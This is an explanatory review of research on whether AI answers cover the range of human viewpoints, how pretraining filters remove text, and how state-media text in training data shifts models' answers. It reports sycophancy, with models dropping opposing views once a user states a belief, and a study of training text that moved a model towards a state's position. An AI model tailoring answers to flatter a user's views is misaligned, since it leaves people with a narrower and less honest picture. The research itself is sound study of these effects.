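A model's answer covers a viewpoint if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4, which stands for "mostly represented". Coverage is the share of viewpoints that the answer covers:

Coverage(*M*, *x*) = (1 / |*W*(*x*)|) × Σ 1{*y* ∈ *M*(*x*)}

Here *M* is the model, *x* is the question and *W*(*x*) is the set of viewpoints on it. The sum adds 1 for each viewpoint *y* in that set that the answer covers. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all questions. In the weighted version, each viewpoint counts in proportion to the number of participants who hold it.

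The question on gun control produced six viewpoints, and OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them. About 61% of participants held the first, that stricter laws would reduce violence. About 5% held the second, that some regulation is acceptable but people have a right to own guns. The model's coverage was therefore 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage was about 0.66. The other seven models scored zero on this question. Their answers may well have mentioned several positions, but no group gave any of those answers an average rating of 4.

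The two versions can differ widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered 4 of the 8 viewpoints on whether Russia is an ally, but only 7% of participants held one of those 4. It covered a smaller share of the viewpoints on firing government workers, 7 of 19, but 76% of participants held one of those 7.

#### What the models scored

Poole-Dayan and colleagues report an overall range of 0.35 to 0.41. The table shows each model's scores, adjusted for question difficulty.

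| Model | All 60 questions | All 60, weighted | 15 political questions | 45 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
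| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

Only Gemma 3's unweighted score for all 60 questions differed from the average by more than chance would readily explain, so the ranking of the other models means little. The ranking also depends on the subject. DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the rest.

A hypothetical model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.169, so the real models did better than that. If a viewpoint counts as covered whenever at least one of the eight models covers it, the score rises to 0.687, which still leaves almost a third of the viewpoints uncovered. Asking several models would help a good deal, though few people will read eight answers to one question. Pooling also gives every group eight chances to reach an average of 4, so luck may account for part of the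 gain.

More surprisingly, an imaginary model that covered only the largest group on each question would get a weighted score of 0.524, and every real model except DeepSeek V3 scored lower. The models must therefore often have failed to satisfy the largest group, even when they satisfied smaller ones. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group disagree more about whether an answer represents them.

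The averaging rule probably matters too. Suppose 24 people in a group of 36 rate an answer 4 and the other 12 rate it 3. Two thirds feel mostly represented, but the average is 3.67, so the viewpoint counts as missing. In a group of one, a single rating of 4 is enough for the viewpoint to count as represented. The paper's formal definition is less strict, requiring only that most holders of a view feel represented. The low weighted scores are therefore poor evidence that the models ignore majority opinion.

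Larger groups tended to give higher average ratings, but the correlation was only 0.25. This fits the worry that minority views fare worse. The averages for tiny groups are very noisy, so the true relationship could be stronger.

#### Scores for newer models

Developers have since replaced all eight models with newer ones. To estimate the newer models' scores without recruiting more people, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how the original participants would rate new answers, based on each person's written view and ratings of other models. On the 15 political questions, the predicted scores were 0.348 for Grok 4, 0.327 for GPT-5.1 and 0.188 for Gemini 3 Pro. The predicted scores for the eight older models ranged from 0.197 to 0.329, so the newer models showed no consistent improvement.

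These predictions are rough. They missed people's actual ratings by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.70 for averaging a person's ratings of the other models. The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.88 between predicted and human OvertonScores, but each test behind that figure used predicted ratings for only one model and human ratings for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by predicted scores alone gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking, mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.68.

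### Does neutrality come at the expense of coverage?

OvertonBench borrowed questions from Model Slant, so the researchers could check whether models that cover more views also seem more neutral. In Model Slant, people compared pairs of answers and judged which party each favoured. A score of zero means no perceived slant, and a negative score means a perceived lean towards the Democrats. All seven models in both projects had negative scores.

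Models that seemed more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints. A bland answer might offend nobody but still leave out most of what people believe. The correlation between slant score and OvertonScore was −0.41, and because all the slant scores were below zero, a higher slant score means a more neutral model.

But the result is based on seven models and 15 questions. Even if neutrality and coverage were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would appear more than a third of the time. The result is a reason to measure the two separately, but it is little evidence of a general trade-off.

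Stray and colleagues have much more data, though they measured approval instead of coverage. On a scale from 0 to 1, approval of GPT-5.4's ordinary answers averaged 0.72 among people on the more liberal side of an issue and 0.60 among those on the more conservative side. When the researchers had it write one short paragraph for each side, the averages were 0.69 and 0.68. Including a second view made approval more even, which counts against the idea that neutrality requires saying less. We can't tell from this what would happen with a third or fourth view.

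People approved less of a balanced answer than of one that took only their side. The drop averaged less than 10%, but it was 26% among conservatives judging answers about abortion. Stray and colleagues attribute such large drops to people's dislike of seeing the other side included at all.

Their results also raise the possibility that OvertonBench's OvertonScore partly measures how much people liked the answers. They asked participants separately whether they approved of an answer, whether it was fair and whether it included their view, among other things, and the ratings rose and fell together. People may say that an answer represents them because they like it, or that it doesn't because they dislike it, even if it includes their argument.

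### Collecting views from what people write

Researchers can use opinions that people have already posted instead of recruiting participants. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) introduce a method called PluralEval in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. They collected about 1,200 discussions from Reddit forums on economics, politics and personal disputes. Their software splits each comment into single opinions, groups matching opinions and summarises each group. A language model then judges which of these opinions appear in an AI system's answers.

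Coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed, because the models left out opposing opinions. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with the person they are talking to. A resident who mentions that she opposes a cap on rentals may read fewer arguments for it than a neighbour who asks neutrally. Benchmarks that use mostly neutral questions, such as OvertonBench, probably overstate the range of views that people with firm opinions see.

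In a related test, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 which of two opinions was more popular in a discussion. It was right 77.4% of the time after a neutral prompt and 71.2% after a prompt that stated the user's belief. The user's opinion affected both what the models said and how well they judged other people's views.

PluralEval is cheaper than a survey, but it has weaknesses. Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues acknowledge that their results are specific to that platform. The model that judges coverage agreed with human raters on 80% of a test set. In most of its errors, it treated a subtly different opinion on the same topic as a match. PluralEval also counts an opinion as covered if it appears in any of several answers to the same question, but a user normally reads only one.

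*PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates, gives another reason for caution about automated scoring. The language models it tested counted too many distinct viewpoints and misread concessions. For example, the sentence "A cap would free some flats, but only new building will lower rents" supports the zoning argument, but a model that misreads the concession might also count it as support for a cap.

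#### The same points, but fewer perspectives

People can raise the same points and still hold different views because they combine and weigh those points differently. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, tried to capture this using Goodreads reviews of 100 books. Their program first grouped sentences that made similar points, for instance about the plot or the author's style. It then grouped whole reviews by their mix of points, and each group of reviews counted as a perspective.

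When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 to write reviews in the roles of many different invented people, the reviews covered 97.9% of the points but only 33.8% of the perspectives. Across all five models and three ways of prompting, coverage of perspectives ranged from 28.5% to 51.6%. Human reviews that the researchers had set aside covered 97.6%.

A lack of exposure to human reviews is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The researchers estimate that one collection of web text used to train two of the models contains about 150,000 Goodreads reviews. But the measured gap depends on a coarse method that sorted all the reviews of a book into just five perspectives and sometimes grouped praise with criticism. The models were also small or are now old.

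The finding suggests a weakness in counting claims when a question is contested. An answer about rentals might mention rents, tourism, owners' income and zoning but combine them only in the way a supporter of the cap would.

#### A human ceiling

Yang and colleagues compared models with people on three creative tasks: thinking of uses for a rope, listing unrelated words and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They turned each response into an embedding and counted a human response as covered if some model output had a close enough embedding. Suppose four people suggest "lasso cattle", "lasso cows and steer", "create a swing" and "wear it as a belt". A model that suggests lassoing cattle and making a swing covers three of the four responses.

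Five small open models covered on average 35% of the human responses on the rope task, 39% on the word lists and 47% on the fan fiction. A second sample of human responses, equal in size to the models' output, covered about 89% on each task. The gap was smallest for typical responses and largest for unusual ones. Making the models' word choice more random raised coverage on the rope task from 21% to 50%, but more of the output then fell outside the range of human responses.

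The tasks don't involve political opinions, and the fan fiction comparison is uneven, because the models wrote complete stories on request while the human texts were excerpts from a fan site. The second human sample is still valuable because it shows what score one could realistically expect. Poole-Dayan and colleagues didn't test answers by human writers, so nobody can tell how far a model's score of 0.39 is below what a careful journalist would achieve at the same length. The theoretical maximum of 1.0 would sometimes require a single answer to satisfy 19 groups.

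### Which views belong in the reference set

Every coverage score depends on the list of views that an answer is supposed to include. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) adapts the OvertonScore to medical cases with two possible recommendations, and checks whether a model's explanation discusses values in favour of both. The average score was 0.86, more than twice the level in OvertonBench. It is much easier to cover two sides that the researchers defined beforehand than a dozen groups of people who each want to find their own views in the answer.

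Poole-Dayan and colleagues say that the list should contain every reasonable answer. They use the definition from Sorensen and colleagues, which requires either some evidence or substantial public support. But their program included whatever groups emerged from the votes, and some were tiny. On universal basic income, one of the six viewpoints belonged to 1.7% of the participants, or one person out of about 60. One person isn't substantial public support, and nobody checked whether there was evidence for that person's view.

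A sample of this size can also miss views. If 2% of Americans hold an opinion, a random group of 60 people will include nobody who holds it about 30% of the time. OvertonBench includes nobody outside the United States. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed work on all three kinds of pluralism up to October 2026 and found only four papers that met their criteria for measuring whether answers cover the range of views. None of the four measured this separately for individual countries or demographic groups.

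#### False balance and due weight

The main objection to rewarding coverage is that it encourages false balance. OvertonScore's formula gives credit for each viewpoint an answer covers and does not penalize baseless ones. Both OvertonBench and Stray and colleagues limit the problem by choosing questions about values. For example, whether to tax carbon is a question about values, unlike the factual question of whether the climate is changing.

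Real disputes often mix values and facts. People who disagree about capping rentals may disagree about fairness to owners, but also about how much rentals raise rents, which researchers can study. Some people also see false balance in disputes that are mainly about values. One participant in a study by Stray and colleagues objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because they thought the other side was simply wrong. If every such complaint justified leaving a view out, few views could be included.

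Under Wikipedia's long-standing policy on due weight, editors should give each significant viewpoint space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources. They should generally leave out the views of tiny minorities, except in articles about those views. The number of people who hold a view doesn't affect how much space it gets. If most published research on the city's rents blamed the zoning rules, that argument would get the most space, even though only 10% of residents make it.

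#### Equal coverage or weighting

The unweighted OvertonScore counts a view with 5% support equally with one that has 61%. The best argument for this is that readers need the most help with the views they are least likely to meet elsewhere. A sentence about zoning takes little space, and residents who have never heard the zoning argument can't ask for it. With weighting, even deliberate omission of that argument would lower a model's score by only 0.10.

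However, when all views count equally, the score depends on how the program divides them. An answer that covers the cap's supporters and the owners, but not the zoning reformers, scores 2/3, or 0.67, if the reformers form one group. It scores 2/4, or 0.50, if the program splits them into those who want taller buildings and those who want new suburbs. Its weighted score is 0.90 either way. Equal counting can also give one participant with an unusual view as much influence as half the sample.

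Weighting by prevalence avoids both problems and reflects the idea that an answer should serve most of its potential readers. But popularity is a poor guide to whether an argument is sound. Popularity also varies between populations, and a measure weighted by national opinion would reward models for ignoring issues that matter only to a small community.

Wikipedia's rule comes closer to weighting by evidence, which is the strongest protection against false balance on factual matters. A theory that fails every test shouldn't gain space because a fifth of the public believes it. But evidence can't settle how to weigh an owner's freedom against a tenant's need for a home. Someone also has to decide which sources are reliable, and these are mostly institutional. Residents who suspect the council of undercounting rentals would find their view discounted because official figures don't support it.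 An answer could partly address this by reporting the suspicion and what independent counts have found.

Much of the disagreement shrinks when inclusion and emphasis are treated separately. A coverage score records whether a view is present, while due weight is mostly about how much space it gets. An answer that gave three sentences to the cap, two to the owners and one to zoning would respect the balance of opinion in the city, and it could still cover every view if zoning reformers felt that a single sentence represented them. The medical study measured the two separately, and the models scored 0.61 for emphasis and 0.86 for coverage. Their answers usually mentioned the considerations on both sides but tended to give more space to those that favoured the models' own recommendations.

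Researchers could also publish the weighted and unweighted scores with a list of the views each answer left out. *Narrowing the Horizon* criticises existing coverage measures for not showing which topics are missing. Zoning reformers, for example, would care less about a score of 0.67 than about whether the missing third of the debate is their own view.

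## How filters choose the text that models are trained on

The zoning argument can be lost before training begins, because developers discard most of the web text they collect. Researchers study this stage mainly through open corpora, collections of training text that anyone may inspect. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers now rarely release their filtering code or its results. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 didn't mention filtering training data for harmful content.

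### Crawling and language identification

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a free archive of part of the web. Publishers can tell its crawler to stay out, and a tenants' group that organises on a messaging app leaves no pages to collect.

Web text also covers countries unevenly. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, an older corpus made from Common Crawl, and found that servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of its English pages. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03% as many, though both have tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is only a rough guide to where the author lives, but *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) also reports an imbalance in newer data, with more than 100 times as much text about cultural topics for some regions as for others.

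Software then identifies each page's language. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) dropped pages whose best language score was below 0.65. Only 48% of the original documents remained after this step. Many of the discarded pages contained no real prose, but this kind of software can also reject genuine English. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested a second program on pages that another had already classed as English. The second program rejected pages from eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as those from northern Europe. Some of the rejected pages contained local names that led it to misidentify the language, and others gave the same text in two languages.

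### Blocklists and toxicity filters

A blocklist is a list of forbidden words or web addresses. C4's developers used one that was first made to keep obscene words out of a search engine's suggestions, and they removed every page containing any word on it. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

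Of the identity terms the researchers checked, the blocklist was most likely to remove mentions of sexual orientations. In a sample they read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Some of the removed pages discussed laws on same-sex marriage, so the blocklist removed arguments on a contested question along with pornography.

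The blocklist also removed 42% of the pages that a classifier labelled African American English and 32% of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% for White-aligned English. These figures are uncertain because the classifier was trained on tweets and often errs on web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers to read C4 pages that the same classifier had labelled African American English. Even where the classifier was at least 90% confident, these readers found features of the dialect in only 23% of the pages. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms or musicians' names.

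Toxicity classifiers score text for abuse instead of matching words as a blocklist does. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran several on web sentences that mention real people. The classifiers removed less than 1% of the mentions, while C4's blocklist removed 2.3% of mentions of Western men and 4.2% of mentions of Western women. Part of the gap between men and women comes from pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most frequently removed occupation among Western women. The classifiers also gave different results from one another. One flagged only 36% of the sentences that were flagged as toxic by the classifier used for the open corpus Dolma.

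Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's blocklist had flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. The comparison leaves out sentences that no filter flagged, so we can't tell from it how much text about transgender people a corpus loses overall. Two linguistics students who judged a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, but the researchers had deliberately filled that sample with disputed cases.

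None of the four filters flagged a sentence in the sample that accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to gain voters. The filters screen for slurs, abuse and sexual words, so a political opinion in ordinary language will usually pass.

### Rules about form

Developers also apply simple rules about what a page looks like. FineWeb is a widely used open corpus of about 15 trillion tokens. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), FineWeb's developers removed a page if 12% or fewer of its lines ended in punctuation, if repeated lines made up at least 10% of its characters, or if at least 67% of its lines were shorter than 30 characters. Rules like these remove menus and product lists, but they would also remove most poems and perhaps a campaign page made up of slogans and meeting dates.

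When Lucy and colleagues applied one common set of filtering rules, it removed 47% of pages from fashion sites and 19% of pages from legal sites. Removal rates varied much less by region, from 26% for northern Europe to 31% for eastern Asia.

### How the GPT-3 quality filter worked

Developers build a quality filter by training a small program on two sets of text, one that they regard as good and one of ordinary web pages. The program learns which words and phrases distinguish the two sets, then gives each new page a score between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles the favoured texts. Developers do not teach it which claims are true or which arguments are sound.

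*CCNet* (2019) describes an early filter that sorted web pages into thirds by how well a language model trained on Wikipedia could predict them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a different approach, which OpenAI used for GPT-3. OpenAI's examples of good text were Wikipedia, a collection of books and WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. Reddit's mostly male users therefore helped to define quality. In 2016, 43% of them called themselves liberal and 19% conservative.

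For each page, the GPT-3 team drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which mostly gives small numbers and occasionally a large one. They kept the page if

Pareto draw (α = 9) > 1 − score

In the software they used, the draw exceeds a number *x* with probability (1 + *x*)^−9. Putting 1 − score in place of *x* gives the chance of keeping a page:

(2 − score)^−9

| Score | Chance of keeping the page |
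|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 0.8 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% |

The randomness let in a few pages that looked nothing like the favoured texts. *The Pile* (2021), an open corpus, used the same rule with α = 3 and its own classifier. That kept 24% of its Common Crawl text, whereas α = 9 would have kept 6%.

Small differences in score lead to large differences in how often the rule keeps a page. Suppose zoning reformers' pages make up 10% of the debate and score 0.8, while everyone else's score 0.9. The filter then keeps the reformers' pages at about 46% of the rate of the others, which reduces their share to about 4.8%.

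### Whose pages scored well

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. School newspapers were useful because the researchers could match each one to census data on its area. Articles from richer, better educated and more urban areas scored higher. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found that a school's average score rose by one percentage point with a doubling of local home values, or with a 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. These effects are modest, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

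The subject and style of an article mattered more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. Writing in the first or second person lowered the score by about 5 points. Under the GPT-3 rule, a drop of that size reduces a page's chance of selection by roughly a fifth to a third, which puts a tenant who writes "I lost my flat" at a disadvantage to a reporter who describes the same eviction.

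When the researchers used such a filter to score about 17,600 news articles, they found no significant difference in scores between outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and those rated unreliable. This weakens the argument that the filter removes unreliable claims.

Two years later, Lucy and colleagues covered far more of the web. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used those pages to identify who ran each site and where, and applied ten filters. If a developer kept only the top 10% of pages, a filter trained on Reddit links would keep 32% of pages from news and media sites, and one trained on Wikipedia would keep 26% of pages from university research sites. If the developer instead removed the bottom 10%, the Reddit-based filter would remove 25% of estate agents' pages. In a debate about rentals, filters like these would favour newspapers and academics over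 people in the property business.

Lucy and colleagues found that almost every filter favoured individuals over organisations, even on the same topic, partly because organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. They had expected the opposite, because organisations can pay for professional editing. A zoning campaigner's personal blog might therefore do better than a holiday-let company's site. The researchers also found that the filters removed slightly more pages by people in less prestigious occupations, but they found no significant relationship between a country's wealth and its scores.

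*Data Caricatures*, by Deas and colleagues, compared how 16 newer filters scored web pages labelled as African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and pages labelled as mainstream White English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American Language pages. Two of the three exceptions had been trained on Wikipedia, which suggests that encyclopedic reference text does not explain the whole problem.

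This experiment relied on the classifier that native speakers had found unreliable, and its mainstream texts were about one and a half times as long as the dialect texts. Both problems could distort the comparison. In any case, the dialect is very rare in the finished corpora, making up about 0.18% of documents in a lightly filtered corpus and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the most strictly filtered one. The speakers also thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker.

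### What newer corpora do instead

Developers of recent open corpora have mostly replaced the random draw with a fixed cut-off, and many have changed how they define quality. For FineWeb-Edu, developers had a language model rate sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a smaller program to copy the ratings. According to *GneissWeb*, keeping pages that score at least 3 leaves 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, while a cut-off of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion. *DataComp-LM* (2024) used example answers for training assistants and popular explanations from a Reddit forum as its standard for good text, and kept the top 10% of documents. By contrast, *Dolma* (2024) avoided quality classifiers and relied on rules about form.

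Filters that select for educational value may still reward an encyclopedic style, even though their standard sounds less tied to particular publishers. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their information. Average scores rose with all three classifiers they tested. Depending on the classifier, about 5% to 7% of the rewritten pages passed a cut-off that the originals had failed.

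This is unusually direct evidence that form matters apart from content. A filter could accept only the drier of two versions of the same argument by a zoning campaigner. However, some of the originals may have been badly written, and rewriting may have made them easier to learn from.

Filters for other languages often start from an English classifier. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) concludes that the adaptation doesn't add regional or cultural bias if the original classifier and the embeddings are unbiased. Research on English filters gives little reason to assume they are unbiased. *propella-1* (2026), which rates pages on several properties instead of one, adds that a single cut-off may be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others.

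### Duplicates and extra weight

Developers also remove repeated text. In one method, software drops a paragraph if more than half of its five-word sequences have already appeared. This probably helps minority views, because a news agency story printed in fifty papers no longer counts fifty times. But a petition posted by 500 residents may also count only once, in which case the training text no longer reflects how many people supported it.

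Finally, developers decide how often to train the model on each source. Dodge and colleagues report that filtered Common Crawl made up 60% of GPT-3's training mix. An enlarged WebText supplied 22%, two collections of books 8% each and English Wikipedia 3%. The favoured sources thus influenced GPT-3 both as training text and as the standard that other pages had to resemble. Many of them were institutional. In a public copy of WebText, 1% of the web domains supplied 75% of the documents, and the BBC and the *Guardian* supplied the most.

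Developers can also give extra weight to less common text. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe a model for 34 European languages. They repeated text in the smaller languages up to about two and a half times, which raised Latvian from 9.8 billion to 22.9 billion tokens.

### Why developers filter at all

Raw web text contains a lot of spam, machine-made filler and abuse, and training on it costs money. The *Dolma* team found that its filtering rules improved a small model's performance on a standard test, but the gains from filtering can be small. In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), an educational filter for Arabic raised average accuracy on ten tests from 34.03% to 34.70%. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri and Duchi (2026) argue from their experiments that with enough computing power it is best not to filter at all, because large models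 benefit even from supposedly poor text. If that holds for the largest models, developers could keep many more pages without making their models less capable.

Unfiltered training data would include abusive text, but quality filters don't reliably remove it. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested a Wikipedia-based filter that removed about 15% of sentences but kept roughly nine in ten of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful.

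Coordinated propaganda gives developers a stronger reason to filter. If a government runs a thousand websites that all take its side, the number of pages is a poor measure of how many people agree. Removing some of those pages could bring the training text closer to what people actually think.

Bergmanis and colleagues openly filtered their Russian training text by source and topic. They first blocked web domains linked to propaganda and disinformation, drawing on official lists of sites banned in the European Union. The remaining text still contained anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so they used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by topic. They then deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

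Blocking domains is targeted, but filtering by topic group is much cruder. A Russian exile's essay against the war uses many of the same words as a state broadcaster's defence of it, and a support page for gay Russians would share keywords with an attack on them. The method could therefore remove criticism of the Russian state along with state propaganda. The team doesn't report how many of the deleted documents were propaganda. The five benchmarks it used for the base model test grammar, reading and exam knowledge, so they wouldn't reveal a missing political view.

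### From lost pages to lost viewpoints

Most of this research counts pages, dialects or mentions of groups rather than viewpoints. Speakers of African American Language disagree about rent control, as other people do, and many also write in mainstream English, so a corpus could lose most pages in the dialect and still contain every position its speakers hold. A corpus could also lose the reasons a group's members give for their views, even if it keeps the group's vocabulary. Missing pages are better evidence that a model will understand a group's language poorly than that it will omit the group's opinions.

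In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to label samples from open training corpora as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither. Olmo 3 was trained first on a broad corpus and then on a smaller, more heavily filtered one. Political documents made up about 6.0% of the first and 4.9% of the second. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents changed little, from 1.77 in the first corpus to 1.66 in the second.

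Corpora that other teams built with different filters also expressed similar positions on eight policy issues, including migration and welfare. This suggests that the choice of filter doesn't strongly change the overall political balance. But the researchers didn't compare any corpus with the unfiltered crawl behind it, so they would have missed a bias that all the filters share. Sorting text into left and right also can't reveal the loss of a small viewpoint such as the zoning argument, which has supporters on both sides.

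The positions in the training text correlated strongly (0.88) with those the models expressed. This makes it plausible that changing the text would change the answers, but a correlation across existing models can't establish that. To test it, researchers would have to train models that differ only in the filter.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained with and without text that discusses AI, testing them for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against developers' intentions. In one comparison, both models also received synthetic text that portrayed AI behaving well. The base model trained on filtered text did slightly better, but the difference largely disappeared after post-training.

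Later training can hide the effect of a filter, but it may not do so for minority views, because developers work hard to train models to behave well and have little reason to teach them the arguments for, say, zoning reform.

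## Whether models repeat the perspective of their sources

A model whose training text on short-term rentals comes mostly from council reports won't necessarily favour the council's position, because it may also have learned how the council's critics write and could draw on either. To show that models adopt the perspective of the institutions that supply their text, researchers need to establish that the text is in the training data, that adding such text shifts a model's answers towards the institutions' position, and that the models people use lean in the same direction.

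The best evidence on all three points concerns governments that control the press. Waight, Yang and colleagues report five studies of China and a sixth that covers 37 other countries in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026).

| Study | What the researchers did | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched an open corpus for state-coordinated text | Descriptive |
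| 2 | Tested whether commercial models could complete state phrases | Descriptive |
| 3 | Trained an open model further on state text | Causal, for that model |
| 4 | Put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and English | Causal for the effect of language, correlational for the effect of state media |
| 5 | Repeated study 4 with real people's questions | As in study 4 |
| 6 | Compared 37 countries with more and less press freedom | Correlational |

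### State text in the training data

The researchers use "state-coordinated media" to mean text that the Chinese state scripts or selects. They took 530,694 newspaper articles that an earlier project had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They then searched for copies of this text in the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl.

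A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state article. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the threshold. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3.3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword.

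Most of the matching documents shared passages with a state article rather than reprinting it in full. Only 12% came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked official domains would leave most of this text in place. Waight and colleagues found that the matches outnumbered copies of Chinese Wikipedia's text, identified in the same way, by 12 to 1. They also report a ratio of 41 to 1, but that compares copied passages across the whole web with pages on Wikipedia's site alone.

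In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched more widely for state media, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. They collected 118 million articles from the FineWeb corpora and labelled each outlet as independent or controlled. In the English crawls, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

The controlled share rose mainly because independent state media shrank. State media overall fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages over the same period. Multiplying the figures puts controlled outlets at about 0.14% of all pages at the start and 0.18% at the end, and independent ones at about 0.22% and 0.01%. Li and colleagues attribute the recent part of this shift to publishers blocking crawlers. The labels are debatable because they date from 2025 and class Voice of America and Al Jazeera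 as controlled. With labels from 2022, the controlled share rose from 33% to 82%.

#### Memorised phrases

Companies don't publish the training data for their commercial models, so in study 2 Waight and colleagues tested whether the models had memorized text from particular sources. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of state-coordinated media and 993 typical of other Chinese web pages. Then they gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether it produced a near copy of the rest.

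Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. Their rates for ordinary web phrases were no higher. If a model can finish such a phrase, the phrase was probably in its training data, although it may have come from a foreign newspaper that was quoting the original.

Waight and colleagues ran these tests in January 2025 and have since repeated three of the six studies with newer models on a companion website. The newer models complete the phrases much more often, but they also complete more of the ordinary web phrases, so the increase probably reflects better memory in general. Memorisation is also weak evidence of influence, because a model can recite a slogan and still criticise the policy behind it.

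### What happens when a model reads more state text

Study 3 tested the effect of state text directly. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese, and trained copies of it further on Chinese documents. One copy was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted news from the state-controlled press on similar topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages.

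They saved each copy after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and used the same English examples to train every saved version to answer questions. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with the original model's, and judged which were more favourable to the Chinese government. A score of 50% would mean the extra text had made no difference.

After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also raised this share, but by less. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After retraining on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was "a democratic country", while the copy trained on ordinary web pages still answered that it was an autocracy.

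Because the copies differed only in the text they were given, that text must have caused the difference. The two sets of news covered similar events, so the subject alone can't explain why scripted articles had the stronger effect. A repeat with Llama 3.1 gave similar results.

The size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models. The copies were trained on the state articles last, and more recent training text tends to influence a model more. The original model also had little ability in Chinese, so it had few other Chinese accounts of the government to draw on. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles are scattered among trillions of words from other sources.

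### The same question in Chinese and English

The effect in study 3 was strongest for questions in Chinese and also strong for questions in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. If commercial models learned from state media in the same way, they should describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

In their fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same 70 questions about China in English and in Chinese. They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, and nine research assistants picked the more favourable answer without knowing which language the question had been asked in. The assistants picked the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions that weren't about China, they picked it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

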